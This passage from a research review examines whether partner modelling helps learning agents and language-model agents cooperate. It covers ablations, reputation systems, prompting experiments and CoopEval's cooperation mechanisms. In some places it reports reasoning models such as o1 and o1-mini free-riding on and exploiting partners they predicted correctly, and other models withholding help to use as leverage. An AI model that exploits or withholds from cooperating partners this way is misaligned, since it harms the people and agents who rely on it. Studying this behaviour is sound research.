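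The result is much weaker evidence about mindreading. A fixed strategy consists of five numbers and has no beliefs or goals to represent. An agent can recognise it by counting how often its partner cooperates after each outcome. Limiting the agents' memory to the previous round would test partner inference more directly. They could still play tit-for-tat, but they could no longer estimate a partner's strategy from a longer record.

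If a company trains an agent and releases it without further learning, that agent is in the same position as the frozen agent, and anyone who can play against it often enough could train another agent to extort it. The frozen agent had played only against fixed strategies, so agents from the full training may be harder to exploit, but Weis and colleagues didn't test them against a partner trained to exploit them.

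### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Huang and colleagues removed parts of their agent, HOP, which assumes that each partner is pursuing one of a few goals. In a four-player stag hunt on a grid, the goals are hunting stags and hunting hares. A hare is worth 1 to whoever catches it, while a stag is worth 10 but takes at least two hunters, who share it. HOP predicts how a player with each goal would move, estimates how likely each partner is to have each goal, and plans its own moves accordingly.

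The agent updates its estimates of its partners' goals in two ways. During a game, it applies Bayes' rule to each move, so when a player keeps approaching a hare, the agent raises its estimate that the player is hunting hares. Between games, it shifts its starting estimate for each partner toward what that partner did in the last game. Huang and colleagues removed each kind of update in turn. In a third version, they removed goals and had a network predict the partners' moves directly. They tested every version with copies that had trained together and with groups of three unfamiliar partners.

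| | Copies trained together | Ordinary learners | Random players | Hare hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full HOP** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| **No updates between games** | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| **No updates during a game** | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| **No goals** | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Removing HOP's updates, either during a game or between games, made almost no difference when it played with copies of itself. With unfamiliar partners, removing either kind lowered the score by 0 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent that moves at random and 1 is the score of a standard learner after long training against those particular partners. Updates during a game mattered most with random players, whose target can't be known beforehand. Updates between games helped with hare hunters, who never change their goal, because HOP had learned from its copies to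 expect stag hunters and had to correct that expectation.

A test with familiar partners can therefore make partner inference look unnecessary when it isn't. Many claims that agents cooperate without it may have this problem, because experimenters often test agents only with their training partners.

Every version of HOP in the table still predicts what its partners will do, so these ablations can't show how an agent would perform without a partner model. The nearest comparison is with A3C, a standard learning algorithm that has neither a partner model nor HOP's planning. A3C scored 0.98 with partners who always hunted stags, compared with 1.00 for HOP, but only 0.55 with random players. In another version of the game, with a single stag, A3C did far better than HOP with hare hunters, 1.00 to 0.51, because it had already learned to hunt hares and so had little need for a partner model.

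In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so these ablations provide little evidence about social dilemmas. Huang and colleagues also tested the full agent in a game where four players clear snowdrifts. Whoever clears a drift loses 4, and all four players gain 6. Four HOP agents earned close to the maximum, while LOLA and A3C agents pursued their own profit and did worse. But a player who clears a drift alone still gains 2 overall, so the temptation to free-ride is weaker than in a true social dilemma.

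### Reputations that agents learn for themselves

In larger groups, an agent can also learn about a partner from others. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of ten agents that met in random pairs to play the donation game. Each agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One part of its neural network, the gossip module, combined its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. After each encounter, the interaction module revised the partner's score based on their last two encounters. The agents learned to assign and use scores from the game's rewards, without being told what a high score meant or what behaviour deserved one. Training also pushed them to agree with their neighbours.

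Agents with this design, called COOPER, learned to cooperate, while agents with a standard algorithm and no reputations ended up defecting. Cooperation dropped sharply when Song and colleagues removed the gossip module, and it never started when they removed the interaction module instead.

The second result follows almost directly from the design, so it isn't strong evidence that agents must judge their partners for themselves. All scores start at 0, and gossip only passes scores between agents. Without the interaction module, the scores can't reflect how anyone behaves, so gossip carries no information about behaviour. The drop in cooperation without gossip is more informative, because those agents could still judge partners from their own experience, and that was not enough to keep cooperation at the same level.

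COOPER agents use a simple form of partner inference that reduces each partner to a single number, which doesn't represent any belief or intention. This was enough for one COOPER agent to get a whole group cooperating. Song and colleagues placed it among nine agents that defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. It kept cooperating until its own score passed that threshold, and the others then began to cooperate with it. It rated them highly in return, and as its ratings spread by gossip, they started cooperating with each other. In a mixed group, it also exploited what it had learned by cooperating slightly less with agents that always cooperated, though not so much less that it ruined its reputation.

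The agents' rules for using reputations were sometimes strange. When every agent was connected to every other, they tended to defect on partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after defecting. By contrast, the best-known successful rules in theoretical work mostly reward a partner for having cooperated. A newcomer that expected such a rule could easily misread a group like this one, even though its members cooperate well among themselves.

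### Judging others by one's own rewards

Researchers often get learning agents to cooperate by adding the partner's reward to each agent's own. Agents from different companies usually can't see each other's rewards. Two methods published in October 2026 work without the partner's reward, but both still use a model of the partner.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have an agent predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions. The agent then asks what it would itself earn in the partner's place and adds this, weighted by *α*, to its own expected return. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. For a single round with *α* = 1, the agent values its options like this:

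| | Expects partner to cooperate | Expects partner to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Defect** | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

It cooperates in both cases, so a selfish partner can take advantage of it. When Morri and colleagues paired such an agent with a standard learner, it averaged 0.7 and the learner 3.7.

The agent therefore has a second policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse the partner's actions have been for it than cooperative ones. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two standard learners earned a combined 2 per round out of a possible 6. Replacing one of them with this agent raised the combined payoff to 5.99, even when both players were still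 learning.

Morri and colleagues' central hypothesis is that an agent that can't see its partner's rewards needs an internal model of the partner to learn when to cooperate. Their main experiments don't test this because they compare complete algorithms. The switch between policies, which responds to the partner's past actions much as tit-for-tat does, may account for most of the success against selfish learners. An ablation that kept the switch and removed the predictions would help show whether the predictions are needed.

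*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the other method, in which each agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what it sees happen to others. In one of the paper's games, five agents can leave a room only if at least three of them pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1 and each agent at the open door gets 10, so the best total, with three pulling and two at the door, is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary learners never pull the lever, because pulling benefits only other agents. An agent that has been through the door itself has learned the reward for doing so, and can recognise the benefit when another agent gets there. When such agents were also given a preference for others to do well, they reached the full 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

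In the river-cleaning game from the previous section, agents that judged others this way and disliked inequality each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group with access to true rewards collected more apples in total, but its poorest member earned nothing. In a third game, where agents had to leave some apples uneaten so that more would grow, groups with access to true rewards earned the highest total, partly because the other agents estimated each other's rewards poorly.

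This is a basic form of perspective-taking, unusual in that the agents estimate each other's situation only during training. Afterwards, each one acts on its own observations and no longer needs the estimates. Something like empathy can therefore shape a cooperative policy without being part of it, so an ablation on the finished agent could miss its contribution entirely.

The method is also easiest to apply when agents resemble each other. In the main experiments, every agent earned the same reward for the same event, and each received the others' observations and actions during training. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, the group still cooperated, but those two ate no more apples than the rest. If a partner wants something an agent has never wanted, the agent would have to learn about the partner's goals in some other way.

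### Partner models that nobody designed

The designers of HOP and the two October methods built in a partner model, but a network can also develop one during training without being designed to. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, looked for this in mice and in AI agents.

Pairs of thirsty mice had to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water. About three-quarters of the pairs learned to do so more often than chance, and they did worse when an opaque divider kept them from seeing each other. In a similar task on a grid, two AI agents on either side of a barrier had to reach their ports within two steps of each other. The ports moved from trial to trial, so a fixed rhythm wouldn't work. Each agent could see where the other was, but its network had no separate part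 for modelling a partner. The agents learned to wait, or even step back, when their partner was still far from its port.

Jiang and colleagues then examined the units of the agents' networks. Information about the partner accounted for more of the units' activity than in agents that earned rewards separately. Some units, which they called "hold" units, were most active when the agent was close to its port and the partner was far from its own. "Proceed" units were most active when both agents were close.

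Removing either group of units made successful trials much rarer. Agents without proceed units poked 73 percent less often, while agents without hold units poked about as often as before but missed more because they failed to wait. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect, as did removing a larger random set whose activity varied as much as that of the hold or proceed units.

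The agents therefore relied on information about their partner that they weren't designed to represent. The hunting predators in the previous section likewise learned to represent their teammate's distance from the prey. An agent built without a partner model may still learn one, and researchers can find out only by looking inside the network for information about the partner and disabling any they find.

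The mouse results are less specific. Jiang and colleagues silenced neurons throughout one brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex. This made cooperation worse, but they acknowledge that they have yet to test what specific groups of neurons contribute. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* nevertheless presents the removal of units from the AI agents as confirming that specialised circuits drive cooperation in both brains and AI.

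Tracking a partner's position is also much less than mindreading. The hold and proceed units respond to two distances that the agent can see, and any agent that solves this task must compare them. An experimenter could test for something closer to a belief by moving the partner's port while the partner's view is blocked. An agent that represented what its partner believed would expect the partner to go to the old location, while one that only tracked positions would not. Both agents also received the same reward, so neither could gain by free-riding.

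*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same task, tested whether a separate place for partner information helps. Its agents had two attention heads, the parts of a network that select which inputs to use. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped significantly better with new social situations than agents with one head or a conventional image-processing network. That fits the HOP results, in which modelling partners mattered most when they were unfamiliar, although the second head may also have helped simply by letting the agent attend to two things at once.

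## Telling language models to think about each other

Jiang and colleagues could disable the units that carried information about a partner to test whether their agents relied on it. Researchers who study large language models, the text-generating systems behind many current AI agents, usually change the prompt instead. They tell some agents to consider what other agents will do, leave this instruction out for the rest, and compare the results.

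A model that isn't told to think about its partners keeps whatever ability it already has to do so, so comparing models with and without the instruction is not a true ablation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the false-belief test as one of the most widely used tests of mindreading in people. Someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the subject has to say where the first person will look. In *TOM2VEC* (2026), Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues gave a version of this test to Qwen3-8B, a small model, which answered correctly 74 percent of the time without any special instruction. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues found that models in one household simulation also brought up their partners unasked in 10 to 53 percent of their decisions.

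If telling agents to think about each other makes no difference, mindreading may be useless for the task, or the agents may already have been doing enough of it. If the instruction does make a difference, something else in the added text, such as a hint about strategy, may be the cause.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game that agents can rarely win by all doing the same thing. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

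Suppose ten agents must name numbers that add up to 234, and each keeps guessing the middle of the range that remains. They all start with 25, which makes 250. They eventually reach 23, which makes 230, and then 24, which makes 240. They can't hit the target as long as they all name the same number. They could if four chose 24 and six chose 23, but nobody assigns those roles. Groups of people reliably solve this game by settling into different roles.

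Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. The first prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The second added a persona, which was a short biography of, for example, a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guess to complement the group. The third prompt therefore gave agents a strategy as well as telling them to think about each other.

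The agents told to think about each other settled into the most stable and distinct roles. Theirs were the only groups in which three agents' guesses, taken together, helped predict how far off the whole group would be in the next round. But their overall success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

Riedl also measured synergy, which is information about what happens next that agents' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, two agents might each guess high or low at random, and their group might overshoot in the next round exactly when the guesses match. An observer could then predict the overshoot from both guesses, but one alone wouldn't help. Synergy doesn't require agents to understand each other, and Riedl notes that it also occurs in much simpler systems.

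The results for synergy depend heavily on the method. By one measure, synergy was significant in 37 percent of the plain groups, 44 percent of the groups with personas, and only 18 percent of those that also had the instruction. In a stricter test, which accounted for what agents would do if each just followed the feedback, only the groups with the instruction showed synergy.

Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when they combined it with redundancy, meaning that agents' guesses also carried overlapping information. Riedl estimated that the instruction raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 7. The instruction could have this benefit without improving overall success if it also did harm in some other way, but the estimate is weak evidence that it helped.

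Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using about 100 groups per condition. They solved the game this often:

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the instruction, and three of the four models did worse with it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. The personas raised success in all four models, although they contain nothing about the other players. They may have helped by making the agents different from each other, since in the main experiment it didn't matter which personas a group had.

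Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes got stuck in that reasoning and never answered. For example, if 8 had been too low and 9 too high, it would go back over the rules, consider whether the others had changed their guesses, try out numbers for them, and start again. Its reasoning often correctly described the group as going back and forth, but it could not find out what the others would do next. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once.

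### When partners reason to different depths

Mindreading can also fail because partners do it to different depths. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* tested every pairing of three depths. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings, and any other agent assumes that its partner's level is exactly one below its own. The paper found that two level-1 agents get in each other's way.

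In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. They earn 5 points each when they choose differently and nothing when they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A:

| Agent's depth | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | No expectation | Switches to B |
| **1** | Switch to B | Stays with A |
| **2** | Stay with A | Switches to B |

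A level-2 agent therefore acts just like a level-0 agent. If the two meet, both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and they never score. The level-2 agent fails because it overestimates how much its partner reasons. A level-1 agent would have succeeded with the same partner.

The experiments with Llama 3.3 70B followed this pattern. When agents could see only their partner's last choice, pairs whose depths differed by exactly one level scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored 0. On two small grids where agents had to get past each other, the well-matched pairs needed 6 to 8 steps on average, while the others took 23 to 30 (the limit was 30). In the cooking game Overcooked, well-matched pairs delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps, compared with 84 to 100 for the rest.

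The researchers then built an agent that adapts its depth. It tracks how often each depth would have predicted its partner's moves and uses that record to choose which prediction to respond to. With partners of fixed depth, it scored at least 70 of the 75 points. When two adaptive agents played each other, the version that always used the most accurate depth so far scored 0, probably because both kept adjusting in the same way at the same time. A version that picked a depth at random, favouring the more accurate ones, averaged 68 because the randomness gave the two agents different roles.

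Matching depths mattered less when the researchers added a third option, which let more combinations score, and made the model's choices more random. Badly matched pairs then averaged 35 to 66 points and well-matched pairs 46 to 74. In Overcooked with a mixture of partners, the adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps on average. A standard reinforcement learner without a mindreading module took 49, although it had the advantage of training on the game.

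### Predicting a partner or just watching it

In Szlatincsán and colleagues' household simulation, a robot and a simulated person share chores such as moving plates to the kitchen. A separate copy of a language model controls each one, and the two can't discuss their plans. The researchers could let them see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room, let them pool what they knew about where objects were, and require each to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They tested all eight combinations on 1,000 tasks with four models. The results for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful model, were:

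| | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Wasted effort without prediction | Wasted effort with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No shared information** | 82.3% | 75.2% | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| **Pooled object knowledge** | 82.2% | 75.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| **Sight of the partner** | 83.6% | 78.4% | 28.1% | 26.7% |
| **Both** | 82.4% | 80.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Across the four models, requiring predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16, so requiring predictions did not generally make agents duplicate each other's work. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents left jobs to a partner they expected to do them, and that nobody did the job when the prediction was wrong. The two Llama models mispredicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time, even with complete information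 about the house. Agents that had to predict also received a longer prompt describing their partner's possible actions, which may account for part of the effect.

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model when no other help was available. An agent that sees its partner carrying a plate can leave that plate alone without working out the partner's goal. Pooling object knowledge shortened tasks by up to a quarter, but by itself it made Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, less successful. That model may have been unable to identify which changes in the house its partner had made.

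In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the model. Three agents supplied food, medicine and security to city districts whose health fell when supplies ran low. The researchers could add either or both of two sections to each agent's answers. One was for its beliefs about the other agents, and the other was for its own beliefs about the situation, which a logic program checked for contradictions. They used five models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did well in every version. Weaker models often predicted the other agents wrongly and coordinated worse as a result, though Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the section on other agents. The agents also posted their plans in a shared memory, which reduced the need to guess each other's plans.

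A correct belief about a partner is useless if the agent doesn't act on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) calls this failure the belief-action gap and measures how often an agent starts or continues a job that no longer fits what its teammate is doing. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) compares two ways of using a belief graph, a record of what each player knows. In one task, agents chose correctly at most 20 percent of the time when the graph was only part of the prompt. They chose correctly every time when a program used the graph to work out the consequences of each action and restricted the model to a shortlist. Mindreading clearly helped in this task, although the program did most of it rather than the model.

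### Training a model to predict its partner's reasoning

Sivakumaran and colleagues tried to make the model itself better at mindreading. They had two copies of Qwen3-8B work together and recorded ten snapshots of one copy's internal activity as it reasoned about its next move. They then trained the other copy to predict these snapshots from what it could see itself. The trained agent generates ten such predictions, which are strings of numbers and not words, before it reasons about its own move. It received no reward for doing well at the task. The average scores in three Overcooked kitchens were:

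| | Score |
|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | 94.7 |
| **Instruction to think about the partner** | 96.4 |
| **Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words** | 97.6 |
| **Majority choice from three attempts** | 98.7 |
| **Training to predict the snapshots** | 106.7 |
| **Access to the partner's actual intention and next action** | 117.7 |

Knowing the partner's plans added 23 points, so this knowledge is useful even though the instruction had only a small effect. The agent could also get it from a message, without mindreading. The instruction helped less than taking the majority choice from three attempts, which involves no extra thought about the partner. The instruction also didn't make the model better at saying what its partner believed about it. The untrained model answered 42 percent of such questions correctly, the model with the instruction 40 percent, and the model trained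 on the snapshots 52 percent. Guessing would give 17 percent.

The snapshot training is therefore better evidence for the value of mindreading than the prompts. It also raised the score by an average of 17 points when the partner was GPT-5.4, which the agent had never trained with. Comparing it with training in words shows that the form of the prediction matters. But the extra computation might help by itself, so to isolate the effect of modelling the partner, Sivakumaran and colleagues would also need an agent trained to predict snapshots of its own reasoning.

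### Do these results apply to social dilemmas?

In nearly all of these tasks, the agents want the same outcome. The results therefore show how well mindreading helps agents coordinate, but not whether it stops them from free-riding. Even perfect mindreading can't do that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Sivakumaran and colleagues did test negotiations between parties with partly conflicting interests. The share that ended in a deal rose from 62 to 71 percent with snapshot training, but with only 100 negotiations the difference was not statistically significant.

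Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*. They tested 41 models in six group games, most of them social dilemmas. In one, ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100. Whatever they leave triples in value and is split equally. A player who takes a unit gains 1 and loses only 0.3 from its share of the pool, so a selfish player takes everything it can. If all do this, each gets 10 instead of the 30 they would get if nobody took anything.

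Kumar and colleagues scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome if everyone is selfish. Telling models to think about the other players moved the score toward the group's best outcome by 0.035. Telling them to reason step by step had no effect. The choice of game mattered far more, with scores 0.47 worse in the pool game than in a coordination game where nobody gains by putting in less effort than the others. The 0.035 is an average over all six games, so the effect may be different in the social dilemmas. Where the instruction does make models more cooperative, it may work by making them more considerate rather than better at predicting others.

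*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) withheld information from agents instead of removing an instruction, which is closer to a true ablation because a model can't recover information it never receives. Qiu gave 50 agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, different personalities and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent was told what share of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Cooperation was between 37 and 48 percent with this information, depending on the network, and about 24 percent without it. In separate two-player games, cooperation stayed at about 49 percent when Qiu removed the history of play with the partner.

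The network percentages count pairs in which both agents cooperated, while the two-player percentages count individual choices. If each agent cooperates 49 percent of the time regardless of its partner, both will cooperate in 0.49², or 24 percent, of encounters. So without information about their neighbours, agents in the network seem to have cooperated about as often as those in the two-player games. Giving them this information raised cooperation above that level, possibly because agents copied the majority, which does not require mindreading.

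The history may have made little difference because the agents mostly acted out their assigned personalities. Those with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76 percent of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22 percent. Agents with no personality and no information about their opponent's cooperated 7 percent of the time. These results don't show that language models in general ignore a partner's past behaviour, especially since Qiu removed the history only in two-player games.

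A long history can reduce cooperation when models reason about it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, with a history length of 80, asking one model to reason before it acted lowered its cooperation from 85 to 8 percent in the traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. Reasoning harmed that model most in this game, and many capable models cooperated every time in simpler games, whether or not they reasoned first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, but Kumar and colleagues found no difference on average between reasoning and non-reasoning models across their six games.

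## Changing the rules under which language models interact

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which should help them predict what other players will do. In several experiments they were also more selfish. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models, each with one version that reasons first and one that doesn't. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them in a pool, which doubles before the players share it equally. A contributor loses 50 points whatever the others do, but all four finish with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. In 100 one-shot games, the models contributed this often:

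| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 99% | 93% |

The versions in a pair may differ in ways other than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out its reasoning. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent without them. They then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

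*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave agents a way to punish free-riders. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and chose the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions, which Llama never did. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, rarely gave so little at its low and medium reasoning settings, so reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding.

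One of o1-mini's explanations shows why social understanding may not be enough for cooperation. The model wrote that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that nothing in its group enforced contributions, so it would earn most by giving nothing. It had inferred what its partners would do and used this to exploit them. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning does not contribute to social intelligence, which they define as making decisions that optimise outcomes through interaction with others. By that definition, a model that predicts its partners well but free-rides until cooperation collapses isn't socially intelligent. The results count against the narrower idea that predicting others is enough for cooperation.

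The models had no stated goal in either experiment, so the generosity of the non-reasoning models may just be a habit from training. Bad assumptions about partners can also prevent cooperation when models lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks of this kind in which some models still withheld help. Their private reasoning showed that they understood the shared objective but treated help as something to bargain with.

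### Four mechanisms in one prisoner's dilemma

A designer who can't control what agents want may still be able to change the rules under which they interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four cooperation mechanisms, which are rules that make it in each agent's interest to cooperate without changing what the agents want. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

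With repetition, the same two players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Against a partner that permanently stops cooperating after a defection, an agent earns 10 on average by always cooperating and 7 by always defecting.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. The arithmetic is the same if everyone refuses to cooperate with known cheats, but players must agree on who counts as a cheat. Suppose Bob's record shows that he defected against Carol while she cooperated. He may have been exploiting her or punishing her for cheating someone else. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version that shows only Bob's own recent games and another that also shows Carol's earlier games, those of her earlier partners, and so on.

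With mediation, a player can let a third party choose for it. The mediator announces its rule in advance. For example, it might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
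| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for an agent than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. The agent therefore doesn't have to predict whether its partner will delegate or defect.

Contracts work the same way for language models as they did for Christoffersen and colleagues' learning agents. If a contract makes a defector pay its partner 2, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

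### What theory guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if all players strictly prefer the same outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, selfish players can obtain that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium under any of the four mechanisms. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round.

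The proofs all use the same kind of strategy. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, but if anyone deviates, or if the players fail to adopt the right mediator or contract, everyone falls back on the original equilibrium. The threat to stop cooperating is credible because following the strategy remains each player's best choice even after someone deviates.

The one exception is when players see only a partner's own record. Tewolde and colleagues can then guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but not that the threats of punishment are credible. If Bob punishes Carol, his next partner sees a defection and can't check whether Carol deserved it, so Bob may be better off not punishing her. The longer record solves this problem in theory.

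The theorem also doesn't rule out bad outcomes. If everyone expects everyone else to defect and to reject any contract, defecting is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Experiments are needed to show whether language models find the better equilibrium.

### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and the winning proposal became available to all of them.

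Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three social dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players contribute to a pool that grows by half before they share it. The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

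| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation (partner's own record)** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| **Reputation (longer record)** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
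| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This changes how we should read the earlier experiments, because turning off a model's reasoning doesn't make it cooperate once it has clear instructions to pursue its own payoff.

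The last column shows the results of simulated selection among the models. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and let those that earned more become more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out and most of the little cooperation disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and the average rose to almost 1. Qwen3-30B, for example, was at first the second most successful model in the public goods game with contracts, but the second least successful by the end. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because each model's payoff depended on a changing mix of partners.

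Repetition caught up with contracts under selection, although it needs no mediator and no one to collect payments. Much of its lower initial score therefore came from particular models that handled it badly. However, the simulation only changed how common the six models were. It didn't let them learn or add new models that had learned to exploit the others, so a score of 1.000 doesn't mean a mechanism is safe from exploitation.

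### Why reputation did worst

The ranking largely follows how much each mechanism requires agents to judge one another. Under a suitable contract, an agent can ignore its partner's character. With a good mediator, it only has to see that delegating won't leave it worse off. Repetition requires it to keep track of one partner, while reputation requires it to interpret how strangers treat other strangers.

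The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58 percent of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history at all. They also did worse with the longer record, although in theory it should help them distinguish players who cheat from players who punish cheating. In a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the models saw fewer past rounds. *The Memory Curse* gives a similar example for repeated play without explicit reasoning. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 percent when it could see 80, while Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time in both cases.

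Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the difference may be due to "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it. This is broader than judging other agents, since a long record might confuse a model that had no trouble judging them. Contracts also alter the payoffs, and the models could vote on contracts and mediators but not on how to interpret a reputation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to judging others.

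Two results don't fit a simple ranking. In the trust game, repetition beat both mediation and contracts. In the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, the two kinds of reputation did best, with average payoffs of 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5, and contracts did worst of the four mechanisms, with 4.33. Models can evidently use a stranger's record when the stranger has no reason to cheat. In that case the players don't need a contract, and weaker models can misunderstand it.

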